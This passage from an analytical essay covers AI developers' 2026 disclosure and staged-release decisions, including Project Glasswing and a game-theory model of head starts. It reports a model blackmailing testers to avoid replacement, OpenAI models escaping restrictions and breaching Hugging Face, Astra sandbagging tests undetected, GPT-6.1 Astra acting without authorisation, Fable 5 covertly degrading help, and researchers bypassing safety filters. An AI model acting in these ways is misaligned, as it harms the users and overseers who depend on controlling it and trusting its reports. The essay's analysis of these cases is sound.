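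Early disclosure can also speed up rivals. Companies worry that competitors will change their own plans to beat a published release date, or will infer a model's strength and cost from the computing power behind it. A developer can avoid most of this by giving the information only to a government, but then the schools and job centres that Belfield wants to help will not hear about it. For most items on his list, he concludes that companies must weigh the commercial cost against the benefit to society, but he does not explain how. The GitHub leak suggests a distinction between methods and release dates, since rivals could use a working method immediately but would have learned from a release date only how long they had.

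A third objection is that early warnings are often wrong. In 2019, OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, but later released it. According to the Straits Times opinion column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI's work. People who remember several such warnings may ignore the next one.

However, a warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out to be a false alarm. Suppose a hospital can spend $20,000 checking its pumps to prevent an attack that would cost it $500,000. It should act on any warning with more than a 4% chance of being right (20,000/500,000). If warnings are right 5% of the time, 19 out of 20 will be false alarms, but a hospital that acts on all 20 will still save $100,000. The staff who did the 19 unnecessary checks may not think they were worth doing. Larkfield can preserve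 some trust by giving the probability at the start, so that hospitals know to expect false alarms.

Finally, outsiders often cannot check an early claim. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached its Critical level, it published no scores. But a developer can let a few people check the evidence before it publishes anything. Larkfield could give outside evaluators the model and the pumps. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of its test report, a short code that does not reveal the report's contents. When the report comes out, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that Larkfield had not altered the report. The hash would not show whether the tests were any good, which only the evaluators could judge.

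### How expected headlines change what developers disclose

Developers also consider how a disclosure will look to the public. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the company shut it down.

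Headlines said that Anthropic's model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that people on social media also attacked Anthropic over a test in which the model reported unethical users to the authorities. Some said they now distrusted both the model and the company. Anthropic had hoped its openness would push other developers to be safer, but Goldman thought they would probably say less to avoid the same backlash.

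This worry is reasonable, because if Larkfield and a rival find the same fault and only Larkfield publishes it, hospitals will be choosing between a company with a known problem and one without a known one. But the evidence that Anthropic's experience silenced other companies is weak. Goldman's examples of reticence are Google, which published a thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release in March 2025, and OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April. Both happened before the blackmail headlines. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, even though the finding was unflattering. Outsiders do not know which results companies have withheld, so they cannot rule out that the headlines had an effect.

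Anthropic's critics were partly reacting to a summary of the test that left out its artificial setting, which a journalist could have found in Claude Opus 4's system card. GPT-4's system card, by contrast, included an alarming story about the model without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The writer Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story in nearly the same form, and a journalist who checked the system card would not have found the missing context.

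Reporters tend to quote a sentence rather than a page, so a developer should put the conditions and the result in the same sentence. For example, Larkfield should write "In a test ward without patients, and with access to the ward's network, our model stopped 9 of 20 pumps" rather than "Our model can shut down infusion pumps." The longer sentence is still alarming, but it is harder to turn into a misleading headline. Goldman also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that the people who most need this information are the small minority who follow the technology closely. They would benefit from the full 120 pages, but a two-page version would be more useful to most other people.

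A developer may also worry that people will take an admission of a problem as boasting. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published the report that describes the GitHub leak. The model responsible had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, two months earlier. OpenAI had trained it to work for very long periods, and found that it kept working around restrictions where earlier models had given up. The company paused internal access, built new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

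Zvi Mowshowitz called the report candid and wrote that OpenAI had kept it off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. OpenAI's report confirms the failures and the pause but does not mention how the company chose to publicize them, so the claim about its motive rests on Mowshowitz's account. The claim is plausible because a model that can escape a closed test is both a safety failure and impressive engineering. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, did post about the report in the company's name, so OpenAI was not trying to hide it. But if Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI showed a real warning to fewer people because it was afraid of looking boastful.

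In its report, OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad behaviour when it replayed earlier tasks, but left out how many tasks it had replayed and what share of the bad actions the safeguards had missed. It published the report several weeks after it had begun restoring access, too late for outsiders to comment on whether it should.

### The Hugging Face disclosures

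By the time the report came out, OpenAI was dealing with a worse incident, which Hugging Face was the first to disclose. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed the police and other authorities but did not know which model was responsible. It told users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software.

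On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident that its models had caused during a test of their hacking ability, apparently because they were looking for the test's answers. It named the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. Further details followed over five weeks.

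| Date | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test |
| 28 July | They had also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services; the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release |
| 29 July | The evaluators METR and Redwood Research would investigate the models' behaviour |
| 26 August | Its staff had seen early signs of the problem in late May |

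OpenAI disclosed the intrusion quickly once it knew, but it was slow to find out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the company's first alert about the intrusion to 19 July and its discovery of the link to Hugging Face to 20 July, a day before it went public. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission, and the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

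The order of events also changes how the first announcement reads. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. The headline on OpenAI's post presented the incident as a partnership between the two companies to address a security problem. In its report of 20 July, OpenAI had also reassured readers that it had observed no serious circumvention of its new safeguards for several weeks, but it had deliberately left those safeguards off during the hacking test.

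It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have gone public without Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face was already working with forensic specialists and the authorities, who might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's admission about the missed signs in May is better evidence of openness, because outsiders were much less likely to discover what an OpenAI team saw inside the company's systems.

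Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him arguing that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the breach, with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI's own update at the time was only seven bullet points, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing the company to publish more.

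Hugging Face had its own interest in how people understood the incident, because its business benefits when developers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company had disclosed that commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had used an open-weight Chinese model instead. This disclosure was useful to other defenders. But Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Delangue later shared posts crediting the Chinese model with a heroic defence, although the model had only examined the records after the attack. Delangue also wanted $100 million to build up the Hugging Face community's defences.

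Common Dreams collected replies from other critics. David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, did not think OpenAI deserved praise for admitting that it had put people at risk. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue" because she thought the word confused real autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that people had set. Fatimah (2026) attributed the idea to OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, but the company's post of 21 July did not use the word.

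OpenAI's August findings support part of Khlaaf's argument, because training had reinforced similar cheating. They also complicate it, because neither "rogue" nor "faulty reward" describes all the agents well. Some noted in their written reasoning that they were probably exceeding the task and carried on, while others refused to take part.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued that governments cannot rely on companies to volunteer safety information and cannot wait for the tests that precede a commercial release. The unreleased model supports his argument, since OpenAI never intended to sell it and no pre-release review would have covered it. Laws on reporting such incidents are one possible remedy.

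### The charge that warnings are marketing

Since at least the release of GPT-4, critics have accused AI companies of using fear as advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) argued that frightening claims about a product encourage people to try it. By 2026 the charge was common enough that SMC Spain asked three specialists about it at a briefing for journalists, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026).

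The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she also accused companies of drawing attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Companies could answer the first criticism with test results, but the second could be right even if every warning were sincere and accurate, because news coverage of human extinction leaves less room for coverage of working conditions.

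The timing of some warnings looks bad. On 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Anthropic had filed a week earlier. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the next day Dario Amodei published an essay calling for binding regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* offers two readings. The companies may want rules that restrain their competitors as well as themselves, or they may be protecting their reputations in advance with essays that require no sacrifice.

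Pachocki's warning in *An Alien Mind* (2026) is a good test case because he published it on 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue until AI systems drove their own development. He believed that nobody was prepared for the consequences and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce mandatory safety standards.

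Some of the essay does help OpenAI. Pachocki described Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, praised ChatGPT's health advice, and said OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but had more urgent priorities. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that the world would need them for defence, which helps OpenAI because it sells AI for that purpose.

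But Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main method for checking its models, which is to read their written reasoning. That admission would be odd in an advertisement, because it would not reassure a business customer deciding whether to trust Astra with its files.

Such admissions don't prove sincerity. The Straits Times column cites research going back to the 1940s which found that an argument can be more persuasive if it acknowledges its own weaknesses, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. A clever advertiser might therefore admit a weakness in order to persuade. To judge sincerity, readers need evidence that would be expensive or risky for an insincere company to produce.

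One kind of evidence that a company's warnings are sincere is an action that sets it back, such as OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident. Astral Codex Ten argues that a company would not invent an incident that forced it to do this, but concedes that the argument would fail if OpenAI turned out to have needed the break anyway for technical reasons. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Mowshowitz judged that the company's promises were more than just talk, provided that it kept them. However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra ten weeks after Pachocki had called for slowdowns. His warning had not stopped new releases, though this does not show that he was insincere, since a company can delay training and still sell what it has finished.

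The timing of warnings over a longer period would also help show whether they are marketing. If a company has a major launch in 10 weeks of the year and issues 20 warnings, about four should fall in launch weeks by chance (20 × 10/52). If 12 did, the reason might be marketing, or it might be that developers finish their safety tests just before a launch and so have most to report then. An observer could learn more by comparing warnings that come with new test results with those that do not. Marketing would explain warnings that keep appearing around launches even when the tests have found nothing new.

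A sincere company should also be willing to support a specific law that would cost it money, and to tell investors what it tells the public. Stock market filings are useful evidence because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in them to protect the company from lawsuits. An estimate of how likely a danger is, or a statement of what the company would do about it, would be more informative than a mention of the danger in a long list.

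Not every warning fits the marketing theory. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses the fears of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he thought AI might wipe out humanity. Since Coxon gave up his job, he was unlikely to be advertising the company's products. Jones more reasonably complains that Coxon gave little detail about how the catastrophe would happen and that journalists seldom asked. He also claims that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, but METR's study of Anthropic later provided some.

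The motive behind a warning matters most when people cannot examine the evidence. If Larkfield gives the health regulator its test records and the regulator's engineers stop the same nine pumps, the regulator can order repairs without deciding whether Larkfield wanted to save patients or win customers. Pachocki's readers in September could not make such a check because he did not publish the internal results he relied on. Eleven weeks later he published OpenAI's loss figures, which outsiders could analyse, but they still had to trust the company's measurements.

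## Staging or withholding access

Larkfield's decision about who can use its model is separate from its decision to warn hospitals that the model can stop infusion pumps. The company could release the model to everyone at once, keep it to itself, or give it to pump manufacturers a few months before other customers. Staging access can allow time to watch for misuse, for defenders to repair their systems, and for institutions to change their rules and habits.

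### Four ways to stage a release

A developer that stages by size releases a small version of a model before the large one. This lets it see what people try to do with a weak model before a strong one can help them. Staging by size works badly for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. If a version that completes 11% of its attacks causes no trouble for six months, that is weak evidence that a larger version that completes 60% will cause none.

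Giving the full model to approved users first mainly gives the developer time for repairs. The developer has to choose people who can make those repairs, and has to know who its users are. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

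Fable 5 was an example of staging by function, in which everyone gets the model but filters block its most dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap in the filters would still be some way from anything dangerous. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model and tells the user.

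The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed these filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that this would interrupt ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

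Users may resent discovering a restriction that they would have tolerated had they been told about it. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse help with some AI research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model to either refuse such requests openly or pass them to a weaker model and tell the user.

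A developer that plans to let people download a model can also delay publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. While the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add a filter or switch the model off, as Anthropic did on the day of the government's order. It cannot recall a downloaded copy, and whoever has one can train the safeguards out of it. The delay therefore helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when it sees serious misuse.

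### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

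*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. OpenAI partnered with four research institutions to study GPT-2. Cornell University examined how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and found diminishing returns from making the model larger. The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas tested ways of detecting its writing. In May, OpenAI published samples from all four versions, so researchers could train detectors on the largest model's text six months before anyone could download the model.

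OpenAI's staff also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. The staff found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no large-scale misuse and only a few explicit plans. Participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which would mean its warning had briefly attracted the people the company was worried about. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

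Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing other researchers from checking its work. Students at Brown University responded by building and publishing a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November, OpenAI had concluded that withholding the full model would no longer stop anyone determined to have one.

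Staging may have prevented misuse of GPT-2, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Nobody can tell which, because OpenAI didn't release the full version in February. But the delay produced detection research and early evidence about misuse, and OpenAI gave up little by waiting because it was not selling GPT-2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger in 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview was already finding flaws in software that billions of people use. The public first learned of the model in March, when human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about it. The draft warned of models that "can exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Attackers could read this before Anthropic announced any help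 for defenders. Some defenders had probably started work by then, since Anthropic said in early April that many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks.

The planned announcement came on 7 April. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to release models as strong as Mythos once the safeguards were good enough.

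Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost entirely without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Maintainers had repaired the flaws in these three examples before the announcement. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details.

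Outside testers supported parts of this account. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. XBOW, a security company, called Mythos Preview a significant step up on its own test of website attacks.

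In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's figures don't settle this, because its engineers may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic acknowledged that public models could find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, but said they were less effective at exploiting them. The UK institute tested whole attacks rather than the search for flaws, so its result supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation but does not refute Schneier. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them while the flaws remained unrepaired, but doing so left outsiders unable to check most of what it said.

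On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, so they may have finished the work in that time. But a water company that read the 2 June post would have expected more time before a public release. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest cybersecurity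 functions to more security professionals, with three levels of access.

### Whether defenders used the head start

Defenders had nine weeks between the launch of Project Glasswing and the release of Fable 5, plus whatever time Fable 5's filters added. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Some partners issued fixes quickly. Mozilla made 271, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

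Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had these results by 22 May.

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity that the model found | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those of the 6,202 that people had checked | 1,752 |
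| Those that proved real | 1,587 |
| Those that proved high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Anthropic noted that many of its flaw reports were recent, and that it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had not announced. But it found that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

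After almost five months, few of the flaws had been fixed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's total had grown to 26,153 findings, of which the ledger listed 202 (0.8%) as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 (1.6%), and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws, but these figures come from Anthropic's own records.

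The percentages exaggerate the problem because many of the 26,153 findings were minor or unconfirmed. The time needed to fix the serious ones is a better measure. In May, Anthropic expected its scan to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Maintainers had made 421 fixes in five months, and at that rate they would need almost four years to fix that many.

Large companies with their own engineers used the head start well, but much of the open-source software they depend on remained unrepaired. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in free usage as it gave in donations. Partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws and write patches, but free usage does not pay volunteers to check and install those patches. Power and water companies that joined on 2 June had at most a week before Fable 5 came out. After that, they relied on Fable 5's filters to stop attackers from using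 the same capabilities. If Larkfield runs a similar programme, it should judge success by how many pumps have been updated, and offer manufacturers engineers as well as the model.

### Calculating how long a head start should last

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of the decision to stage or withhold access. The developer moves first by choosing how many weeks defenders will have the new AI model while attackers have only the previous one. Choosing zero weeks means a public release. The developer can also impose an embargo that leaves both sides with the old model.

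Defenders and attackers then race for up to 48 weeks. Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over about nine weeks. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or wait for the patch and work out the flaw from that, and write an exploit. Once they have an exploit, they can attack every week, and each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users without the patch. The developer wants to keep this damage low, but it also loses something every week it withholds the model from the public.

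The capability gap is the difference between the two sides' probabilities of success, and it exists only during the window. Landolt and colleagues used these weekly probabilities for two of Anthropic's models.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

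A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, and shipping a finished patch always takes one week. Defenders with Mythos Preview therefore need an average of 10.2 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1). Attackers need an average of 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) if they also have Mythos Preview, and 11.7 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14) if they have only Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defenders ship a patch | Attackers have an exploit | Who is ahead |
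|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 13.2 | Week 11.7 | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everyone | Week 10.2 | Week 7.1 | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | Week 10.2 | Week 11.7 | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model doubles the attackers' lead, because its biggest improvement is in writing exploits. If these averages were exact dates, a public release would give attackers 3.1 weeks with no patch in use, then nine weeks in which half of users, on average, were still exposed. The damage would equal 7.6 weeks of attacks on completely unprotected users (3.1 + 9/2). A head start for defenders that lasted throughout the race would reduce this to 3.1 weeks, because attackers would start after some users had installed the patch.

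The full model allows for luck, the defenders' costs and more than one flaw at a time. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this window reduced the defenders' losses by 3.48 times the damage from a week of attacks on unprotected users, and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues also tested how much their results were affected by uncertainty about the probabilities. For each of four changes from one AI model to another, they drew 150 sets of plausible probabilities and solved the single-flaw version of the game. The brackets below contain the middle 80% of results.

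| Change of model | Draws favouring a head start | Median window in weeks | Average reduction in losses | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 (8 to 36) | 4.06 (0.15 to 8.43) | 41% |
| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 (9 to 25) | 2.94 (0.00 to 5.56) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 (2 to 15) | 1.31 (0.00 to 2.71) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 (9 to 15) | 2.17 (0.66 to 3.66) | 23% |

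The advantage of a head start comes from the assumption that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. This is realistic for most software, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws supports it. The best length for the head start is much less certain, because it depends on what each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they chose a cost of 0.05 a week from the range in which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. At that rate, a 24-week wait costs 1.2 and saves 3.48. If each week cost more than 0.145 (3.48/24), a 24-week wait would be worse than an immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The best length also doubled from 12 to 24 weeks when the number of flaws rose from one to two, and Project Glasswing involved thousands.

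GPT-5.1 estimated the probabilities by playing five different security experts and studying benchmark results. The brackets in the table reflect disagreement among the five roles, but not the possibility that GPT-5.1 made the same mistake in all of them.

In the model, attackers also stay one generation behind for as long as the developer wants, but in practice a thief might copy the weights or a rival might release something equally strong. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By early August, OpenAI had Astra, which could break into well-protected browsers. A 24-week window starting on 7 April would have run until 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI used filters to restrict Astra's attack skills, but a less careful rival could have released a similar model without them and ended the defenders' head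 start early.

### Releasing Astra and withholding its successor

A dangerous capability doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating because it judged the safeguards sufficient. It later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with difficult hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that, when testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Because OpenAI could not be sure of catching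 Astra misbehaving, its decision to release the model relied heavily on evidence that Astra would behave well.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model was better than its predecessors at complex tasks without human help, but sometimes carried on without permission and used outside tools even when this could be dangerous. The headline of Hale (2026), *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, could suggest that the model was withheld because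 it was too good at hacking, but OpenAI did not give that reason.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose Larkfield asks a model to test 20 pumps and one pump's password fails. A lazy model stops and reports the problem, while an overeager one looks for a nurse's password. OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base, and seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped before finishing its tasks describes laziness, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI caused this by correcting overeagerness.

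The decision is more credible as a safety measure because OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developers' conference, when it would normally want good news about its next model. But outsiders cannot check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard, or whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.2.

### Delaying the next model

A company can also delay training a model. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, would wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to this and other safety work, and was moving more than 100 others. It would delay pretraining further if the improvements were not ready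 in January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making the next one more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security research during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that human researchers can study a model before it helps build its successor.

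Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about ten hours per week of delay. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped. Postponement was only one purpose of the delay, however. If six weeks of work prevents the theft of a model's weights, it could preserve a head start of several months for defenders.

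Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is finished and which research counts as safety research during the 14 days. The essay treats the announcement as marketing but accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing. Its larger objection is that Anthropic delayed a training run while releasing its current products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

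Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. He argues that such sacrifices set an example and put pressure on other companies to follow it. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that a company could set the same example from second place, so the argument does not justify racing to be first.

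The announcement also hurt software stocks, an effect that a forecaster might easily have missed. Amodei's essay was about slowing down, but he mentioned in it that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had written itself, partly for security, and that Claude had made this faster. Investors saw a threat to software companies, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News.

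### Keeping models inside the company

The easiest way to keep a model from attackers is never to release it. Half of the 20 researchers who addressed the question in the March 2026 interview study expected companies to withhold models capable of AI research. Axios reported in November that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already believed their internal models were too dangerous to release.

Criminals cannot sign up for an internal model, and the company does not have to build filters that withstand millions of users. The public can still benefit from what the model produces. Larkfield could use its model to find faults in every pump on the market and send the repairs to manufacturers, without hospitals needing accounts.

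Anthropic replied to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since it involved an unreleased prototype. Thieves can steal an internal model, and its developer can use it to build a stronger one before anyone outside knows the first exists. An internal model may also be less well understood, since far fewer people have had the chance to find its faults.

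These dangers remain after a company releases the model, however. OpenAI still uses Astra internally, so a public release added the risk of misuse to the existing risks. Anthropic's reply is therefore a strong argument for monitoring and securing internal models, but a weaker one for selling them. Anthropic also earns money from releases, which gives it a reason to prefer them. A release can still bring scrutiny from many more people and give the public a chance to get used to each advance before the next.

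The longer a company withholds new models, the larger the jump in capability the public may face at once. Suppose Larkfield's public model breaks into 9 of 20 hospital pumps, and the company keeps its next three models private as they break into 12, 15 and 18. If the latest model leaked, or a rival released one as capable, hospitals would face all three advances at once. Larkfield could reduce the shock by publishing each model's score while keeping the model private. Hospitals could then follow the trend and plan for it, though they would have to trust the company's scores unless someone else ran the tests.

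## A worked case of mathematical results in autumn 2026

OpenAI announced mathematical results several times in 2026, and mathematicians replied publicly. This makes it possible to compare how OpenAI prepared people with how they responded.

### Warnings before September

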